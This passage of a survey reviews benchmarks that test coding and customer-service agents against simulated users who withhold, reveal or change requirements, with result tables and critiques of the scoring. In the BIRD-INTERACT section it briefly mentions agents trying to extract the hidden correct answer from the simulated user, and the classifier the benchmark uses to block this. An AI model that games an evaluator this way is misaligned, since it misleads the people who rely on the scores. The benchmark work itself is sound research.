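- Behaviour: the user must sound natural, stay consistent, move the conversation forward, avoid too much repetition and genuinely pursue the goal.

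A conversation is valid only if it passes every check. The planner's instructions receive the score

−(share of smaller goals completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

The search gains at most one point for making the agent fail completely and loses five for an invalid conversation, so it gains little from users who obstruct the agent or change the task. In the final test, Sharma and colleagues also discard invalid conversations and retry, up to 15 times per task, until they have five valid ones, and they count any failure in those five against the agent.

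These are the results on 50 of τ-bench's shop tasks, in percent:

| Model | Average, standard user | Average, StressSim | Pass^4, standard user | Pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini still solved 66.8% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, so most were still solvable in the harder conversations. The most common tactic on τ-bench was to reveal information in stages. Others were to hesitate or change course just before confirming, and to make requests in an order where an early action blocks a later one. For example, an agent in the shop that exchanges the first item as soon as the customer mentions it can't exchange a second one from the same order, so a careful agent would first ask whether there was anything else to exchange.

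Two people checked the judges' decisions on 100 conversations. The judges agreed fairly well with them on whether a conversation was valid, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for one person and 0.84 for the other (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The judges were weakest at deciding whether the user had given all the necessary information, and often rejected conversations that the people accepted. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer error, because it keeps unfair conversations out of the results. But it may also leave some agents' mistakes out of the score, because a conversation can fail the information check when the agent guesses a detail before the user has mentioned it.

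Tactics that worked against one model did not always work against another. Instructions developed against the small GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 from 32.0% to 18.4% but had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set of difficult users could therefore miss weaknesses that a search aimed at a particular agent would find.

Simple, hand-written difficult users can still be harder for agents than StressSim's. On MultiWOZ, an older test of travel and restaurant bookings, a user who asked for unavailable services cut Gemini's pass^4 from 91.6% to 16.0%, while StressSim's users cut it to 62.0%. Sharma and colleagues argue that the hand-written user often strayed from the goal, but 98% of its conversations with Gemini were valid at the first attempt.

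All the agents ran with little reasoning, and GPT-5.4 nano played the user, which may be why even the standard scores are low for 2026. StressSim also searches for the worst fair conversation it can find on each task. A pass^4 of 10% means an agent has weaknesses a fair user could expose, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers would run into them.

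## Coding tasks in which the user reveals the requirements gradually

StressSim's simulated customers most often caused trouble by revealing information in stages. Many developers routinely work this way, asking a coding agent for a change in a sentence or two and mentioning the details only after seeing the first version. Several benchmarks recreate this with tasks from single-round benchmarks. They hide part of the instruction, let a simulated user supply it, and check the result with the original tests.

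### Issues with details removed

In the simplest design, the agent gets a written issue with gaps and has to notice them. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which removed most code snippets and error messages. They compared three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue.
- Hidden: the agent gets the summary and has nobody to ask.
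- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user, who has the original issue and knows which files need changing.

Asking questions recovered much of the lost performance. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models at using the answers, solved 89% as many issues in the Interaction setting as in the Full setting, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. But the instructions in this experiment required the agent to ask questions, and without such instructions the models almost never did.

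A second experiment let the agent choose whether to ask questions and gave it either the original issue or the summary. A question counts as needless if the agent had the original issue, and as missing if the agent had the summary and didn't ask. The instructions varied in how strongly they encouraged questions.

| Model | Instruction | Needless questions | Missing questions | Correct decisions |
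|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | You can ask if anything is unclear | 0% | 81% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that you have everything you need | 24% | 9% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that you have everything you need | 95% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification, which was the right choice only when the issue was complete. Llama asked about nearly everything. These models are now old, but the table shows why a test has to count both missed questions and unnecessary ones.

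This method counts any question about a summary as correct, even a useless one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore also measured how much the agent learned. They computed embeddings of the summary and of everything the agent knew after getting answers, then subtracted their cosine similarity from 1. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with about six questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with about four, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. The measure gives trivial and crucial details equal weight. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures how different types of information affect success, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

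### Scoring each question

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores each of the agent's questions separately. Half of its 300 tasks are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are database queries. Annotators gave each task three to five "blockers", which are missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. For example, one query refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

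Many blockers appear only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The agent asks through a tool. A language model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The score combines two measures:

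precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker, has a precision of 8%, a recall of 80% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks only three questions, each resolving a different blocker, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% and an Ask-F1 of 75%. Both agents fail, because the task requires all five answers. An agent that resolved all five blockers with 50 questions could pass, but its Ask-F1 would be only 18%. Ask-F1 penalises agents for the burden they put on the user, so a tester needs the success rate as well.

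The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts, either when they were given all the missing information or when they could use the tool to ask for it.

| Model | Coding, information supplied | Coding, agent must ask | Database, information supplied | Database, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 90.7 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 88.7 | 35.3 |
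| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 86.0 | 17.3 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes these drops steeper than the difference in asking alone would. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. But recall was also low, with no model asking about more than 36.2% of the blockers in the coding tasks.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but still submitted its work.

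Trinh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

Newer models do far better. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) put the best success rate at around 30%. On the December leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but their margins of error are about right for a success rate over 300 tasks. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3, well above the 24% given in the page's own text, so older and newer figures may not be comparable.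 Still, the top score is about twice even the higher figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Starting from a remark

Many coding sessions begin with less information than even an incomplete issue contains. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) replaces each issue in SWE-bench Verified with a short opening message. A language model paraphrased the issue's title and removed any details that would let the agent skip the conversation, and the researchers checked every message by hand. The simulated user has the full issue but can't run code. Before sending each reply, the simulator checks it for invented facts and broken rules and rewrites it if necessary. Human reviewers found no faults in 97.5% of the conversations they examined, compared with 82.5% without this check.

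With a standard coding agent, GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 47.5%. King and Flanigan then instructed the agent to draft a form listing the information it needed, such as the actual and expected behaviour, and to ask about the blanks. With the form, GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% and GPT-5 solved 58.0%.

In another test, the user became unavailable after the opening remark. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. The conversation helped, although both models solved many tasks from one vague remark and the code.

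The score in Dialogue-SWEBench doesn't directly penalise needless questions, but they can still cause failures. In one easy task, the program had to reject improper inputs with an error. GPT-5-mini learned this by asking two useful questions. GPT-5 asked a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on its question about improper inputs and wrote code that silently ignored such inputs.

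### A developer who reviews the work

In the tests so far, the simulated user mostly answers questions. In SWE-Interact, released by Scale AI in June 2026, the user also reviews the code and raises objections. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) chose 25 tasks from each of SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, which involves reorganising code without changing what it does. They favoured tasks with complex instructions containing many requirements.

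The simulator has the complete original instruction but not the tests. It plays a terse senior developer, a persona based on real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. The simulator opens with a brief request, approves any reasonable plan and reveals most requirements only after the agent shows it some code. The agent works in its own container and can send messages to the user. The simulator can read the agent's files and search them with shell commands, but it can't edit them or run tests. It is supposed to raise one problem at a time and leave internal details to the agent.

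One task is to extend a networking library so that a single connection can carry several independent streams of data. After seeing the plan, the simulated developer asks for one function to also return an error. Once the agent has written a first version, the developer specifies the configuration settings. In the next messages, the developer lists six exact names for statistics, corrects the function that opens a stream and asks for a missing method. The agent commits a new version after each message. When it submits the last one, the original benchmark's verifier scores it.

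Raghavendra and colleagues ran each model once with the complete instruction and twice with the simulated developer, played by Claude Opus 4.7 in one run and GPT 5.5 in the other. The interactive figures are averages of those two runs.

| Model | Solved, complete instruction | Solved, interactive | Steps, complete instruction | Steps, interactive | Cost, complete instruction | Cost, interactive |
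|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 | 425 | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 | 181 | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 | 217 | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 | 144 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 54 | 175 | $2.96 | $6.10 |

In conversation, the two strongest models solved about half as many tasks and cost two to four times as much. Kimi K2.6 used relatively few extra steps because it usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user had revealed the remaining requirements. One of the longest sessions had 27 user messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

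### Goal discovery and failure labels

An agent can fail because it never learned what the user wanted or because it wrote faulty code. To tell these failures apart, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 convert each complete instruction into a rubric of 6 to 18 goals whose weights add up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the agent's plan and every version of its code against the same rubric.

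In one task, the agent has to write a function that converts durations into milliseconds. Reading "60" as 60 seconds is worth 8 points, accepting hours, minutes and seconds in any order is worth 9, and rejecting negative values is worth 8. Each goal earns either all of its points or none, and the goal-discovery score is the sum of the points.

In another task, the user wants a library catalogue to match imported authors by external identifiers, such as their Goodreads number. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19 because it dealt mainly with looking up the identifiers. GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 because it also covered conflicting identifiers and merging new ones into existing records.

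Scores usually dropped between the plan and the first version of the code, partly because the judge was more lenient with plans. They then rose as the user gave feedback. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended above 90 on average, yet none solved more than 27% of the tasks. Nearly all solutions that passed the tests had a high goal-discovery score, but many with a high score still failed. Sonnet 4.6 judged its own work as well as the other models', which may have affected its scores.

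GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs, and a run could have several labels:

- Technical bug, about a third of the labels: the agent knew the requirement but wrote faulty code.
- Forgotten requirement, about a third: the user stated it in an earlier turn, but the final code lacks it.
- Misinterpretation or bad assumption, about 14%.
- Missing user requirement, about 12%: the simulator never mentioned something that the tests check.
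- Regression, most of the rest: a later change broke something that had worked.

In one regression, the user of a configuration tool said that lists should be appended when no merge key was given. The agent implemented this, then broke it while handling later requests. When the tests check a requirement that the simulated user never stated, the test is at fault. In one case, the tests call a URL-checking function without a list of allowed sites, but the simulated user never said the list should be optional.

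### How much of the drop comes from gradual disclosure

Chance variation in the single baseline run can't explain the drop for the strongest models. GPT 5.5 solved 36 of 75 tasks with the complete instruction (95% confidence interval roughly 37% to 59%), and its interval in conversation is 18.5% to 32.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding intervals overlap, at about 14% to 32% and 13% to 26%, so its drop of 2.5 points is not evidence of a real loss.

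A second baseline supports this. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a different agent program to run some of the same models twice on the 50 tasks that did not involve refactoring. With the complete instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% and GPT 5.5 solved 51%. Even if both had failed all 25 refactoring tasks, they would have solved 41% and 34% of the full set, still well above their interactive scores.

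It is less clear that gradual disclosure caused the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral simulated user, which had the same task and tools but wasn't told to be terse or withhold information. In the networking task, this user gave the full specification in its first message and approved the first version of the code. The table shows totals across all five models, calculated from the published percentages.

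| Condition | Average exchanges with the user | Tasks solved, out of 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | none | 131 |
| Neutral user (Claude Opus 4.7) | 3.4 | 86 |
| Terse developer (Claude Opus 4.7) | 6.2 | 73 |
| Terse developer (GPT 5.5) | 10.6 | 80 |

With Opus 4.7 playing the user, 45 of the 58 lost tasks (78%) were already lost with the neutral user. The further difference between the neutral user and the terse developer could be due to chance. Agents scored slightly higher in the longest conversations, with GPT 5.5 as the developer, than in the medium-length ones. If agents failed mainly because requirements arrived one at a time, their scores should have kept falling as the conversations grew longer.

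A few exchanges may be enough to cause most of the decline in performance. Laban's team found something similar when they split an instruction into just two pieces. Another possibility is that the simulator loses details when it restates the instruction. As the simulator, GPT 5.5 inspected the agent's files about five times as often as Opus 4.7 did, and Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the higher scores with GPT 5.5 to more complete requirements. Agents may also stop checking their work once the user approves it.

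SWE-Interact has no equivalent of Laban's concat condition, which controlled for lost details. A tester could add one by joining everything the simulated developer said into one instruction and giving it to a fresh agent. If that agent also failed, missing details would explain the failure.

The failure labels give a rough idea of how much missing details could explain. If 12% of GPT 5.5's failed runs failed only because they lacked a requirement, supplying it would raise the model's interactive score by about nine points, to 34%, still far below 48%. The true share could be higher, because 12% is a share of labels and some runs had more than one label.

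Conversation may also make some coding tasks easier, as it did for several models in EgoBench. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) raises this possibility and describes a bug that an older Gemini model, working alone, fixed by changing one line. With a precise simulated reviewer, the agent first put code in the wrong file but corrected it after feedback. With a vague user, it fixed the bug but rewrote so much other code that it broke ten tests that had previously passed. The pilot covers only 11 tasks, too few to show whether conversation helps or hurts more often.

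### When the user edits the code

Developers also change files themselves while an agent is working. Tan and colleagues report that users change code in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Their benchmark tests what happens when such a change conflicts with the task. A separate agent writes a plausible edit of about seven lines near the code that needs repair. The researchers check that the reference solution passes the tests on its own but fails when combined with the edit. When the tested agent opens that part of the code, the benchmark inserts the edit and sends the agent a message about it from the user, up to three times.

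Across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the conflicting edits lowered the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Neither messages without edits nor edits that fitted the task had much consistent effect on the four models tested under those conditions. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from the difficulty of dealing with conflicting code rather than from the interruption itself.

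Of the runs that failed on previously solved tasks, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still in place. The verifier counts this as a failure, but a developer who edits a file during a session may want the agent to keep the change. A careful agent would ask the developer, but the agents in this test could only run shell commands.

### Newer models

The SWE-Interact results cover models from the first half of 2026. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 projects, with a user who can be vague or wrong about the cause. For example, if a program exports dates one day early because it converts the time zone twice, the user might say only that the export "looks off", or might insist that the time zone is fine and blame the template. The user's style changes between turns, following patterns from 20,859 real coding sessions.

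Wu and colleagues object that when the simulator improvises, as in SWE-Interact, changing the model that plays the user can change the task. They therefore fix in advance the opening message, the facts the user may reveal and the sequence of styles. The simulator decides only which fact to reveal next and how to word it.

The program runs the tests after every turn, and the session ends once they all pass. Besides the success rate, Wu and colleagues report a score that rewards finishing early. If K is the maximum number of turns and k the number used, a solved task scores (K + 1 − k) / K and an unsolved one scores 0. With a limit of eight turns, solving a task in three scores 0.75. A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code, for instance because it only asks a question, counts as half a turn, so asking a question lowers the score less than a failed attempt at a fix does.

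On UserSWE, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn (31.9%). By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had solved the most (81.9%), but it ranked fourth on the score that rewards finishing early, where Claude Opus 5 came first. These success rates can't be compared with those from SWE-Interact, because UserSWE's simulated user sees the test results and can steer the agent towards whatever still fails.

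## Projects whose requirements change from round to round

In SWE-Interact, the simulated developer reveals a specification that was complete before the session began. On longer projects, users also change requirements that the agent has already met. The agent then has to alter its earlier code without breaking the parts that should stay the same.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 coding tasks whose requirements change from round to round. A round is one turn followed by a test, and each task has 5 to 15 rounds, for a total of 227. The agent keeps the same files, installed software and conversation throughout a task, and gets the next instruction only if its work passes the test.

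### An eight-round task

*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a commentary on the benchmark, describes a task to write buildctl, a tool that runs the steps of a software build in the right order. In round 1, the agent writes the basic tool, which must reuse earlier results and report circular dependencies, among other things. In round 2, the user wants to split the configuration across several files and use variables in it.

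Round 5 reverses a rule from round 1 that let steps keep running if they didn't depend on a failed step. Now the tool must start no new steps after a failure, mark the remaining ones as "cancelled" and offer an option that restores the old behaviour. The tests for round 5 check the new rule and every earlier requirement that still applies.

Shen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. An extension adds a feature, a correction adjusts existing behaviour, and a conflict overturns an earlier assumption, as in round 5. Every task has at least one correction and one conflict. The tests run the program and check what it does, not how its code is organised, because each agent has a different codebase by the later rounds.

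### Two scores

The single-round score (SR) measures whether an agent can carry out an instruction when all the earlier work is correct. Before each round, the test program installs the reference solution to the previous rounds, and the agent gets one attempt:

SR = rounds solved from the reference code / all rounds

The multi-round score (MT@4) makes the agent build on its own code. It uses fail-stop scoring, in which an attempt ends at the first failed round and all later rounds count as zero. The agent makes four attempts at each task and gets credit for a round if any of them passes it. Because an attempt can't skip a round, this is the same as counting only the attempt that got furthest:

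MT@4 = average over tasks of (rounds passed by the best of four attempts / rounds in the task)

Suppose an agent completes round 1 of buildctl. In round 2 it adds the variables correctly but breaks the check for circular dependencies. The round fails, rounds 3 to 8 count as zero, and the attempt scores 1/8, or 12.5%. If the other three attempts pass three, three and five rounds, the agent's MT@4 for the task is 5/8, or 62.5%. In the single-round test, the broken check would make the agent fail only round 2, because round 3 starts from the reference code. If it solves the other seven rounds, its SR is 87.5%.

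### Results for 13 agents

All the agents used the same program for running commands and editing files, so they differ only in the model. The last column shows the share of tasks each model finished in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | SR (%) | MT@4 (%) | Tasks finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6 |
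| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.4 | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57.3 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 7.9 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 23.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for every model except MiMo. The models rank in the same order on both metrics, except that Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first on SR to third on MT@4, MiMo rises from last to eighth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus swap places. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 on SR by only five rounds out of 227, so the change at the top may be partly due to chance.

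MiMo's SR is hard to explain. Shen and colleagues note that 60% of its multi-round failures came in round 1, but this doesn't show why it solved so few rounds when it started from correct code.

### How much of the gap comes from the agent's own code

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the code that agents build up. SR stays between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8, so the later instructions are not much harder in themselves. But fail-stop scoring would produce a gap even if the agent's code were always as good as the reference.

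An agent with a 78.9% chance of passing each round, which is Opus 4.6's SR, would average only about 40% in a single attempt at an eight-round task, because one failure cancels every round after it. If four attempts always failed in the same round, MT@4 would also be about 40%. If they failed independently, the best of the four would average about 78%. Opus 4.6 scored 44.0%, near the lower end of this range, but the gap between its SR and MT@4 doesn't by itself prove that its own code lowered its score.

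The drop over the rounds is similarly weak evidence that models deteriorate. Averaged over all models, the share of tasks still going fell from 46.7% after round 1 to 21.3% after round 5. But 78% of the cases that survived round 1 also survived round 2, and 74%, 85% and 93% of the remaining cases survived rounds 3, 4 and 5. The chance of failing therefore did not rise overall, though the survivors are mostly stronger models on easier tasks, which may hide some deterioration.

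In a further comparison, models that started from the reference code could solve 57.0% of the rounds they had failed in the multi-round setting. The share rose from 15.0% in round 1 to 59.0% in round 7. However, the "failed" rounds seem to include those that agents never reached, which they may well have been able to solve. The comparison counts 2,931 failures in round 7, whereas an analysis of token use found only 54 runs that actually failed in round 6.

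### Regressions and missed requirements

A language model labelled what went wrong in each failed round that an agent had attempted, and Shen and colleagues reviewed the labels. At every level of ability, the main problem in 87% to 90% of failures was a missed requirement, meaning the agent had not implemented something the tests checked.

Regressions were less common, and their share of failures varied with the kind of change. They made up 2.4% of failures in rounds with extensions, 11.2% in rounds with corrections and 6.4% in rounds with conflicts. In another 14.9% of failures in rounds with conflicts, the agent had left obsolete behaviour in place. Regressions troubled the strongest models most in round 2, where they made up 35% of failures, though that is only about six cases.

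These labels don't support the claim in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that regressions are the real bottleneck. Four of the tasks came with a document of the requirements, and the average MT@4 on them was 50.1%, compared with about 21% on the others. The paper concludes that agents more than doubled their success by keeping such a document, but the agents didn't choose to keep one. Shen and colleagues consider four tasks too few to show that the document caused the difference.

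### Objections to the scoring

A round fails if any check fails. According to the commentary, agents often passed more than 80% of the individual checks in failed rounds. Strict scoring makes sense for a requirement that other software depends on, but it means a misspelt field name counts the same as a program that won't start.

Agents also have no chance to recover from a failure. A developer who found that buildctl no longer detected circular dependencies would report it, and many agents could probably fix it in the next turn. Shen and colleagues considered letting agents continue after a failure, but then a later failure could come from either the new instruction or earlier damage to the code. They also considered repairing the code with the reference solution each time, but then agents would no longer be building on their own work. They suggest measuring recovery in a separate test.

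The user in EvoCode-Bench is a fixed script that never answers questions, even ones a careful developer might ask, such as whether a new rule replaces an old one. In 16 of the 26 tasks, the instructions become terse after the first round, and the agent has to work out what the user means from the conversation and the code.

### Conversations that end in a known task

Writing 227 rounds of instructions and tests by hand is slow. Tack and colleagues instead generate conversations with changing goals from existing single-round benchmarks. They use the original task as the last turn and work backwards from it to create the earlier turns.

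In one database conversation, the last task is to count the female customers born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. The user can reach it through three kinds of change:

- Reveal: the user adds a condition, such as the district.
- Revision: the user first gives a wrong value, such as 1960, and later corrects it to 1950.
- Switch: the user first asks for a related task, such as a list of the customers, and then says "instead of listing them, I want the count".

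After a switch, the user doesn't repeat the conditions that still apply. A language model checks that the invented turns don't change the answer to the last task, so the original verifier can score that answer.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved with revisions, with switches and with all three kinds of change together. Each kind occurs twice, so a conversation with all three has seven turns.

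| Change | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions did little harm, but switches did much more harm on maths and database queries, where the model has to drop the old question but keep most of its conditions. The coding differences were two or three tasks out of 50. Oddly, GPT-5.5 did better on search with all three kinds of change than with reveals alone (46%). Agents could make up to 50 searches per turn, so the extra searches allowed by longer conversations may have helped.

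All nine models that Tack and colleagues tested lost between 16% and 23% of their maths score when the conversation included every kind of change. The coding results varied far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 86% to 84%, while GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on reading and searching the code. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score did not drop, had a limit of 200. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether those models understood the user.

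GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of the maths problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. Adding three turns that repeated earlier messages did not lower the score (87.5%), but adding three further changes lowered it to 82.0%. The repeated messages may have helped by restating the conditions, so other kinds of extra conversation could still lower the score.

Tack and colleagues tested whether models lose track of the task by having GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Misunderstanding the task is only part of the problem. When each message restated the current goal and conditions in full, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

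Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on conversations with changing goals raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score on maths problems of this kind from 64% to 76%. Its score on ordinary maths problems stayed about the same.

The method scores only the last answer, so a model can get every earlier request wrong without penalty. EvoCode-Bench, by contrast, ends an attempt at the first mistake.

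### Database requests with a follow-up

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2026) combines an ambiguous request with a second one that depends on the first. In one of the 600 tasks in the main set, a museum employee wants a function that ranks artefacts by which "need urgent care". The agent has to find out that this refers to a vulnerability score, and then ask for the formula, because the designers removed it from the documentation. The employee then asks for the latest risk level of the most urgent artefact, but only if the function works.

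Each task has about four ambiguities, and the simulated user has limited patience. In the conversational setting, the agent may ask one question per ambiguity plus three more, and it gets one chance to correct each failed query. In the agentic setting, it decides when to read documentation, try a query or ask the user. Every action uses part of a budget, and questions and final submissions use the most.

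These are the results for two models from 2025, as a percentage of all tasks:

| Model and setting | First request solved | Both requests solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, conversational | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, agentic | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversational | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agentic | 20.3 | 10.3 |

The ambiguous first request was a bigger obstacle than the follow-ups in Huo and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that follow-ups are harder. The agents in their table solved 51% to 65% of the follow-ups they received. But an agent received a follow-up only on tasks where it had solved the first request, so follow-ups may be harder than these rates suggest.

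GPT-5 ranked last of seven models on first requests in the conversational setting, apparently because it asked poor questions. It solved significantly more tasks when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifications that Qwen3-Coder or o3-mini had obtained.

The simulated user has access to the correct query, so an agent could also try to get the answer out of it. To prevent this, the simulator classifies each question before replying: it is about a known ambiguity, about another reasonable detail, or improper. In a test with labelled questions, ordinary simulators failed to refuse up to 67.4% of the improper ones. With the classification step, the failure rate fell to as little as 2.7%.

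### Whether agents make use of feedback

EvoCode-Bench ends an attempt at the first failure, so it doesn't test how an agent would respond if the user explained the problem. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does provide such an explanation. It has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, such as building the board game Gomoku in five stages, and later tasks build on earlier ones. If the agent meets less than 60% of a task's rubric, a simulated user lists every unmet item and explains why it wasn't met, and the agent tries again.

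The benchmark reports "Pass@1" and "Pass@2", but here the number refers to rounds of feedback on the same work, not to independent attempts. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, as follows:

| Model | Passed within one round, out of 32 | Passed within two rounds, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 12 |
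| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score after the first round, but GPT-5.2 completed eight more scenarios in the second round, and Gemini 3 Pro completed three more. Some of these gains may come from having another try. A comparison with agents told only to "try again" would show how much the explanations helped. Few real users would also supply such a complete list of faults.

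This score also can't show when feedback does harm, because a scenario passed within one round automatically counts as passed within two. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, evaluates the whole solution before and after feedback, so its score can fall. Each of its 55 machine-learning tasks has a graph of which requirements depend on which others. The score is the share of requirements met, counting a requirement only if the ones it depends on are also met.

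One task is to classify the mood of tweets. The program has to load the tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. If only the cleaning is wrong, the solution scores 1 out of 5, because the last three steps depend on the cleaning. An "interviewer" model with access to a reference solution then gives a hint. If the tested model uses the hint to fix the cleaning and leaves the rest alone, the score rises to 5.

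With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the average scores changed as follows:

| Model | Before hints (%) | After hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |

Two of the five models got worse. GPT-3.5 often failed to write out the complete program again after a hint, so it lost parts that had worked. Bad hints are probably not the main reason, since experts rated a sample of 100 hints 4.32 out of 5 on average. These models are small or old, and current ones may handle hints much better.

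The gains partly reflect information that the models could not have worked out themselves. All the models improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment, and one published hint gives the exact name of the dataset and the function that loads it. The judge also marked only 92.6% of the requirements as met in the reference solutions, partly because some datasets were no longer available and partly because it misjudged correct work. The change of less than one point for o3-mini is therefore too small to interpret.

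## Replaying recorded coding sessions with a new agent

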